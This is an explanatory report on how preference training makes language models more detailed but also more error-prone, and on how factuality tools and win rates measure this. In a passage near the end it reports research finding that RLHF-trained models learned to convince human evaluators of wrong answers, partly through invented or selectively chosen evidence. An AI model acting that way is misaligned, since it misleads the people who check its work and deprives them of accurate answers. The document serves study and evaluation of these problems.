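# Detail and Hallucination in Language Models Trained on Human Preferences

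## Preference training, the reference model and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Preference training adjusts such a model towards answers that people, or an automatic judge standing in for them, rate above the alternatives. It accounts for much of the difference between a chat assistant and a program that merely continues a passage. It also tends to make answers more detailed, and some of the added detail is false. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 model a standard course of this training. Its answers to factual questions became longer, with more correct facts and also more errors. On a general test of helpfulness, an automatic judge preferred the newly trained model to its predecessor in almost three out of four comparisons.

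### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, predicting text is a different task from answering a question helpfully. The model produces falsehoods from this stage on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a model fitted well to its training text should be expected to produce some errors even if the text contained none.

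The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good example answers and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked several of the models' answers to the same prompt. Rankings are easier to collect than model answers, because someone who could not write the ideal reply can often say which of two replies is better. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual way to fit that number is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability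 of preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If they differ by 2, a rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good in absolute terms, or accurate. A comparison also does not record the rater's reasons. Zhao describes a medical question where the rater chooses a cautious answer over a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity, so the reward model has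 to infer this from many other comparisons.

In the last stage, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model being trained is called the policy. For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in one update. Preferences can also come from a model. Lin and colleagues had their SFT model grade its own answers and trained on the resulting pairs.

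### The training objective

Developers do not let the policy chase the score without restraint. The quantity that RLHF tries to make as large as possible is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over the training prompts and over the answers that the policy itself writes to them. The first term is therefore the policy's expected reward. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, usually the SFT model. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the same prompts and answers of

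$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. An answer that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model did contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of that movement in units of reward. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small one allows more aggressive pursuit of the score. (The objective has an exact solution, a version of the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers.)

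The KL penalty is useful because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. Without the penalty, the policy can settle on a narrow set of answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. An invented date and a correct one incur the same penalty if the reference model gave both the same probability and the policy has raised both by the same factor. Any pressure towards accuracy therefore has to come through the reward.

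Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The reference model is still there, in both denominators. What counts is how far the policy has shifted the odds between the two answers from where the reference model had them. Suppose the reference model was twice as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, and the policy is now equally likely to write either. The policy does not yet favour the chosen answer, but the odds have doubled in its favour and the loss has fallen accordingly.

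### Anchor in training, opponent in evaluation

In these formulas, the reference model is the model that the policy is kept close to. Evaluations often also use it as the policy's opponent. A judge, either a person or another language model (an LLM judge), sees an answer from each to the same prompt and picks the better one. The policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins, so 50% means the two are evenly matched.

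Often the model that preference training starts from is also the baseline for evaluating the result. Lin and colleagues started DPO from their SFT model and then compared the result with the same SFT model, which gave a win rate of 72.9%. The baseline can also be a different model. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes and compared them all with the SFT model of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their smallest policy had 1.3 billion parameters, so it cannot have started from the model it was compared with.

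Confusing the roles leads to misreadings. Lin and colleagues also report a win rate of 51.2% for their own, more factual training method. This was measured against the model already trained with standard DPO, so it is not a drop from the 72.9%, which was measured against a different opponent. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use the opponent during training, adding to the reward whenever an LLM judge prefers the policy's answer to one from the starting model. They call this model the "base model" whatever training it has already had, whereas Kalai and colleagues use the term for a model that has only been pretrained.

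### False, unsupported, or merely absent from the source

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a claim stated as fact that is false or that reliable evidence does not support. Studies differ on whether a claim must be false to count. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, also includes correct statements that nothing in the training data supports, so a lucky guess at the birthday would still be a hallucination under its definition.

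A third usage applies to tasks with a source text, such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues counted information that was absent from the input, and found that InstructGPT hallucinated 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the pretrained model behind it. This is a real improvement, but it has little bearing on open questions, where the model must supply the facts itself. Some of the improvement may also come from SFT, since the comparison is between the finished model and the pretrained one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which the usages conflict. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is true but contradicts the passage, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the usage.

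Researchers evaluate long answers to open questions by counting atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two. A checker, usually a language model with a search engine or an encyclopedia, decides which claims the evidence supports. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) write $T$ for the total number of claims in an answer and $S$ for the number supported. Factual precision is $S/T$, the share of claims that are supported, and the detail level is $S$. If precision is 70%, the unsupported 30% may include true claims for which the checker found no evidence.

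Detail in this sense is different from length. Chen and colleagues do not measure detail by length because a model can lengthen an answer with false claims, which add no information. In the biographies that Lin and colleagues collected, those written after standard DPO were on average 22% longer than the SFT model's. Correct facts rose by 17%, from 21.1 to 24.6 per biography, while erroneous ones rose by 31%, from 26.8 to 35.0. Measuring information by length would have overstated the gain in correct facts and missed the increase in errors. Precision fell in these biographies, but on another set of factual questions in the same study the average share of correct facts rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, although the number of errors per answer still increased.

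Correcting a score for length does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) subtracts points for long answers on a set of medical tests. On one test, the deduction is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This removes some of the advantage of length, but the deduction is the same whether the added text is true or false.

### Two answers to one question

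In this example, someone asks for an account of a moderately well-known scientist. The reference model gives answer A, and the model after preference training gives answer B. The numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off, and we assume that we know whether each claim is true.

| | Answer A (reference model) | Answer B (trained model) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| True claims (detail level) | 9 | 28 |
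| False claims | 1 | 12 |
| Factual precision | 90% | 70% |

B is more informative than A because it makes 28 true claims and A makes only 9. B is also less reliable, since 12 of its 40 claims are false, compared with 1 of A's 10. A reader who repeats a claim picked at random from B has a 30% chance of passing on an error, compared with 10% for A. B can be both more informative and less reliable because informativeness here is the number of true claims, while reliability depends on the proportion that are true.

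The 70% also overstates the precision of the new material. If B repeats everything in A, it adds 30 claims, of which only 19 are true. The added claims therefore have a precision of 63%, well below the 90% for the claims in A.

Which answer is better depends on how much harm an error does. If each true claim is worth one unit to the reader and each false claim subtracts $c$ units, A is worth $9 - c$ and B is worth $28 - 12c$, so B is better when $c$ is below 19/11, or about 1.7. Errors might do that little harm in a pub quiz, but they clearly do more in an obituary or an answer about drug doses. The reader also usually cannot tell which 12 of B's claims are false.

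Something similar happens with real models, and not only after preference training. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, "tends to make more claims overall" than its predecessor o1, both accurate and hallucinated. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3, while the hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI said the cause needed more research. Because o3 differed from o1 in more than one way, one cannot tell from these figures what preference training does by itself.

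An evaluator could easily miss the difference in reliability between A and B. One measure in the GPT-6 Astra system card records whether a response contains any error, so A and B would each count as one hallucinated response. A judge who reads both answers without checking them sees only that B is fuller than A. Two things therefore need explaining: why preference training would move a model from answers like A towards answers like B, and what an evaluator would have to do to notice the eleven extra errors.

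## How detail and factual accuracy are measured

An evaluator has to check the 40 claims in answer B one at a time to notice its eleven extra errors. Several tools automate this with the same basic procedure, but they differ in which statements they count as claims, where they look for evidence and how they turn the verdicts into a score. These choices can change a model's result more than the training being assessed does. Evaluators usually test helpfulness separately by having a judge pick the better of two answers, without checking the claims.

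### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A fact-checking tool first uses a language model to split the answer into short claims. For each claim, the tool retrieves evidence from an encyclopedia or a search engine. A language model then uses the evidence to label the claim supported or not supported. Finally, the tool turns the labels into a score for the answer and averages the scores across all answers in the test.

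Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set this pattern in *FActScore*. They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They checked individual claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human annotators did the first checks, which cost about $4 per biography, and found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. The researchers then automated the procedure, and the best automatic versions gave averages within two percentage points of the human ones.

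FActScore measures only precision and excludes prompts the model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by writing less. In the automatic test, the smallest versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open chat models, both had a precision of about 40%. But Alpaca made an average of 17 claims per biography, about 10 of them unsupported, while Vicuna made 46, roughly 27 of them unsupported. Min and colleagues advise researchers to report the share of declined prompts and the average number of claims alongside the score.

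Checking claims against only one encyclopedia article also causes some true claims to be marked as unsupported. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of the film *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this claim as unsupported because the director's name is in Wikipedia's article on the film but not in the one on Flaherty.

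The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) uses Google Search instead. Its developers released it with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers (*HalluLens*, 2025). SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that the relevance check also discards claims worth checking, and that the extraction step splits sentences too finely. SAFE turned a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Evidence for the last claim also supports the other three, so one fact can add four claims to the count.

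Song and colleagues built VeriScore to avoid these problems. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning statements of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. The extractor also reads the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name. When three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore has since become a common choice. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, builds on VeriScore because it suits more kinds of question than the earlier tools, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker.

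An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results that VeriScore had retrieved. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore therefore groups contradicted and inconclusive claims together as unsupported, and only about one in sixteen unsupported claims in this sample conflicted with the evidence. Some of the others were too vague to check, and some needed more reasoning than search snippets allow. One example was a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, where no search result mentioned the two together.

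Zhao and colleagues developed a fourth tool, Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation (BAFE), which checks each claim against Wikipedia and then runs one Google search if Wikipedia does not support the claim. They tested it on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access labelled each claim, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. The last three rows of the table come from this test, which did not include VeriScore.

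| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore | BAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | All | Those that pass a relevance check | Verifiable ones | All |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search | Wikipedia, then Google Search |
| Main score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K | Precision |
| Agreement with human labels | 70.0% | 84.5% | – | 89.3% |
| Cost per answer | $0.02 | $0.49 | – | $0.07 |
| Time per answer | 40 seconds | 29 minutes | – | 7 minutes |

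FActScore's 70% partly reflects the design of the test, since the annotators could use any website, while FActScore checks only whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The figure is also compatible with the two-point accuracy that Min and colleagues reported, because mistakes on individual claims can cancel out in an average. In their tests, a checker that used ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims but often overestimated precision, because most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims. A checker that made more mistakes, but in both directions, could come closer to the true average.

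### Precision, recall and the choice of K

Precision says nothing about how much an answer leaves out. The usual measure for that is recall, the share of all the relevant facts that the answer contains. But nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in a biography. SAFE's developers replaced the list with a target number of supported claims, $K$, and combined precision and recall in a score known as F1@K. With $T$ and $S$ again standing for an answer's total and supported claims,

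$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is zero if $S$ is zero. An answer with $K$ or more supported claims has full recall. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so an answer needs both precision and recall to score well.

Answer A has 9 supported claims out of 10, and answer B has 28 out of 40.

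| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Recall at K = 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1@10 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| Recall at K = 20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | **0.82** |

Answer A scores higher if the target $K$ is 10 claims, and B does if it is 20. The ranking reverses between $K = 11$ and $K = 12$.

While an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, so new claims raise the score whenever the share of them that is supported exceeds half the current score. For A at $K = 20$, that threshold is only 30%. If A gained ten claims, four of them true, its precision would fall from 0.90 to 0.65, but its F1@20 would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. A developer who selects models by F1@K could therefore favour additions that are mostly false. Once an answer has more than $K$ supported claims, recall cannot rise, and new claims raise the score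 only if the share of them that is supported is higher than the answer's current precision.

There is no agreed way to set $K$. SAFE's developers based it on the lengths people prefer. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. In the same comparison, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. *FactAlign* (2024) uses $K = 100$ and, like SAFE, asks in every prompt for as many details and examples as possible, so its scores are for models prompted to be exhaustive.

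VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims that all the tested models make in a domain. In Song and colleagues' comparison, $K$ ranged from 11 for ordinary chat prompts to 32 for LongFact. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead, which makes $K$ lower whenever the answers contain errors. With either rule, adding wordy models to the comparison can raise $K$ and so lower the scores of models that have not changed.

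Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 and a later version averaged 43.5. They attribute the drop to lower recall, since the later version wrote about half as many sentences. Chen and colleagues call $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and report the raw number of supported claims.

### What a win rate leaves out

AlpacaEval is a widely used test of helpfulness. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, keep the judging prompt but choose their own opponent.

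A model can easily raise its win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, so the expected win rate was 50%. The tested copy won 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise but complete.

They proposed a correction, now known as the length-controlled win rate. It fits the judge's verdicts with the equation

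$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term compares the strength of the tested model $m$ with that of the opponent $b$. The middle term depends on the difference between the lengths of their answers, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, divided by the typical size $s$ of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. To get the corrected win rate, one sets the middle term to zero, as if the two answers had been equally long, and recalculates the probabilities.

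After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the ranking of models and one based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some sensitivity to length remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length the prompt asked for.

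The length correction estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. It does not estimate how checking the facts would have changed the judge's preference, and it can penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful facts.

The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control, which includes differences in length, headings, bold text and lists in this model. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect of the four. Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational and that long answers may also tend to be better.

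A later study suggests this caution is justified. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models at least ten places in the ranking. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better, so the researchers recommend publishing both rankings. The right adjustment may also depend on the task. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), Chatbot Arena returned to unadjusted ratings for models with web search because style affected those votes differently.

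Neither kind of adjustment accounts for whether the claims are true. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with separate measures of models' world knowledge. Chen and colleagues measured win rates and counted claims on the same six sets of questions, and their results show that a model can win most comparisons while being less precise. The reasoning model QwQ 32B won 68% of comparisons with Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without extended reasoning. It made more supported claims per answer (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%). DeepSeek R1 won 55% of comparisons with DeepSeek V3 despite making fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 against 30.7) and having lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%).

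The judge may have had good reasons for these choices. Claim counts don't measure clarity or organisation, and a list of correct but irrelevant facts would score well. But the win rate alone doesn't show that the preferred models were less accurate. B could beat A because it has 19 more true claims, because its layout is better, or because the judge believed its 12 false claims. *Style Over Substance* (2025) proposes rating accuracy separately from other qualities. Separate ratings improved the accuracy judgements of LLM judges but not noticeably those of crowd workers, perhaps because people can rate accuracy separately without looking up the facts.

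Researchers should therefore report counts of supported and unsupported claims alongside the win rate. These counts also provide more information than precision does, because readers cannot calculate the precision of B's added claims from the figures of 90% and 70% alone.

### How much the result depends on the measurement

Amatya and colleagues tested how stable such counts are. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods intended to make it more factual, and found almost no improvement over the original model. They then scored the answers in several ways. Changing the source of evidence or the value of $K$ affected the scores more than any of the training methods had.

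One problem with VeriScore is that it does not check relevance, so it gives credit for filler claims, which are true but do not address the question. In a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, for example, one model wrote that garden designers consider the soil type. VeriScore also counted twice the claim that someone was a community leader, because the extractor had listed it twice. When the researchers used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, precision for all the models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general factual questions.

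The source of evidence mattered even more. When the researchers rechecked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points (from 35% to 14% for the original model), and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. *FactAlign*, by contrast, reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two counts of supported claims. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because *FactAlign*'s evaluator could retrieve passages from other Wikipedia articles, and a correlation can stay high when every count falls by a similar proportion.

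Different groups of models gave values of $K$ between 5 and 29 for biographies. Over that range, the original model's F1@K fell from 0.44 to 0.33 for the same answers. The order of the models did not change, probably because most of them made similar numbers of claims. A and B change order because their answers differ so much in length. Such a reversal is more likely when a reference model is compared with a model that gives longer answers after preference training. Even here, adding one run to the group raised $K$ from 20 to 23, and the only gain that had not been an artefact of very short answers was no longer statistically significant.

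Some of the variation comes from steps that results tables rarely include. When Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice, fewer than half of the answers produced the same list of claims both times. Scores also depend on how answers without any claims are treated. One model's precision on the general questions was 10% when these answers were scored as zero and 78% when they were left out. The tool also computes precision for each answer before averaging, so the published figure can differ from the ratio of the average counts. The original model's biographies averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, or 43%, but the reported precision is 35%.

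Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time, and most of its mistakes were rejections of supported claims. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably underestimates precision. If a checker with these error rates labelled 28 of B's claims supported and 12 unsupported, about 31 would actually be supported, and B's precision would be 78% instead of 70%.

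The audit's agreement figure measures only how accurately VeriScore judges claims from the evidence it retrieved, because the annotators saw the same search results and could not look further. Annotators in the BAFE study could, so the two agreement figures are not comparable. The audit also found that the relevance filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits, and Song and colleagues' criticism that SAFE's relevance check discards good claims seems to apply to this filter too.

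### Reading a results table

A table that compares the detail and accuracy of two models should let the reader find:

- the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer, for both models
- how often each model declined to answer, and whether those cases count as zero or drop out of the average
- what the checker used as evidence, since a precision measured against one Wikipedia article is not comparable with one measured against web search
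- whether irrelevant and repeated claims earn credit
- the value of $K$ and how the researchers chose it, if the table gives F1@K
- the opponent and the judge behind any win rate, with the raw and length-controlled figures side by side
- some estimate of uncertainty, preferably from comparing both models on the same prompts, because a difference of a point or two may be no larger than the noise from extracting the claims again.

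## Why raters and reward models credit detail they have not checked

A rater who compares answers A and B to produce preference data has none of those figures. The rater gets a question and two fluent answers, and has perhaps a few minutes to choose the better one. An invented date looks just like a correct one, and either makes the answer seem more thorough.

A rater can judge tone, layout and coverage in one reading, but checking the claims takes much longer. Comparing two answers also shows the rater what the less detailed one left out, but not which of the other's extra claims are false, because the less detailed answer does not cover them.

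### Errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much factual errors affect a rating. Crowdworkers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Four language models wrote most of the texts. A separate group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

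The error marks were not fully reliable either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced an answer with the same model's answer to a different prompt. They had told the workers to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so a true statement on the wrong topic should still have counted as true. The workers still marked the misplaced answers as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, and that it influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, an answer that impresses raters with its detail could also seem more accurate than it is.

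In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false. Answer A has the same advantage over answer B, and these workers would probably have missed it.

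Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises ratings, since good answers may sound more confident anyway. Telling the models to be assertive raised their ratings only slightly. There is stronger evidence that an assertive tone makes raters miss errors, although it depends on the researchers' own labels being correct.

The problem can get worse once a model has learned from such ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct, then compared their verdicts with the known solutions. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted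 as right, rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Some of the wrong answers about passages relied on invented or selectively chosen evidence, the kind of detail that a hurried reader accepts without checking.

### Detail and readers' confidence

Ordinary users react to detail in much the same way. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, and did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

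In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 participants a model's answers with or without an explanation, meaning supporting details. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when the details contradicted each other. Detail can therefore expose an error, but only if it gives the reader something to check or compare. Most of B's false claims probably don't contradict anything else in the answer.

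Readers can distinguish some hallucinated text from genuine text, though, and a warning evidently helps. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine text and of versions with minor or major hallucinations. On average, they rated the genuine text highest and the major hallucinations lowest. A warning about hallucination lowered the ratings of both kinds of false text without significantly lowering those of the genuine text. But the ratings for minor hallucinations were closer to those for genuine text, and a single wrong date or job title in a long biography is usually a minor hallucination.

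Detail is only one of several things that affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Semantically richer answers tended to seem more credible, but participants' own characteristics, such as whether they accepted the scientific consensus, mattered more. This result is correlational, and the richer answers may also have been better.

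### What reward models and LLM judges prefer

If the answers people chose tend to share a visible feature, a reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward that feature directly. Length was an early example. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that length correlated with the preference labels in several datasets, and Dubois and colleagues showed, by testing GPT-4 Turbo against itself, that an LLM judge also favours long answers.

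More recent reward models do not all share this preference. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between a correct solution and an incorrect one. In one version of the test, both solutions were about 180 words long. In the other, a language model had padded the correct solution to nearly 480 words without changing the result. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would do equally well on both versions.

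| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is verbose | Average loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

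The oldest model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, does no better than chance when the solutions are similar in length. Its 83.7% therefore reflects a preference for long answers, and the model would presumably favour a long wrong solution too. The four newer models do worse when the correct solution is verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create a bias against length. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, preferred a wrong solution to a verbose correct one 44% of the time.

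Newer reward models may still favour detail despite this result. The padding in a mathematics solution explains the same steps at greater length, whereas B's extra text makes new claims about the world. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised verbosity in the mathematics test but tended to score longer answers higher on a broader set of prompts. The correlation between length and score there was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model, though some of that correlation may exist because longer answers were better.

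Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate such features by rewriting answers. For each question, a language model produced two versions of an answer that differed mainly in one respect, such as the amount of jargon. Three people compared the versions, and the researchers checked whether four reward models and three LLM judges agreed with the majority. Across all the features they tested, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of comparisons.

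The reward models disagreed with people most when an answer only appeared to have substance. For jargon and vagueness, they went against the human majority more than half the time. A vague answer here makes many general claims in place of a few specific ones. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer lists weight, body composition, health and well-being, which covers more topics but is less informative. Vague claims are also harder to get wrong, so rewarding vagueness need not increase the number of false claims as rewarding invented specifics would.

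With lists, however, the reward models' strong preference mostly matched people's. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not in itself a bias. The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models) differed most from people on length and vagueness.

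The training data seems to be part of the explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind their reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Yet in the controlled comparisons, the trained reward models preferred jargon far more often than people did. Averaged over the five features studied, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. A slight preference in the labels may be enough to teach a reward model a strong one. However, the researchers did not vary the training data in this comparison, so the link remains a correlation.

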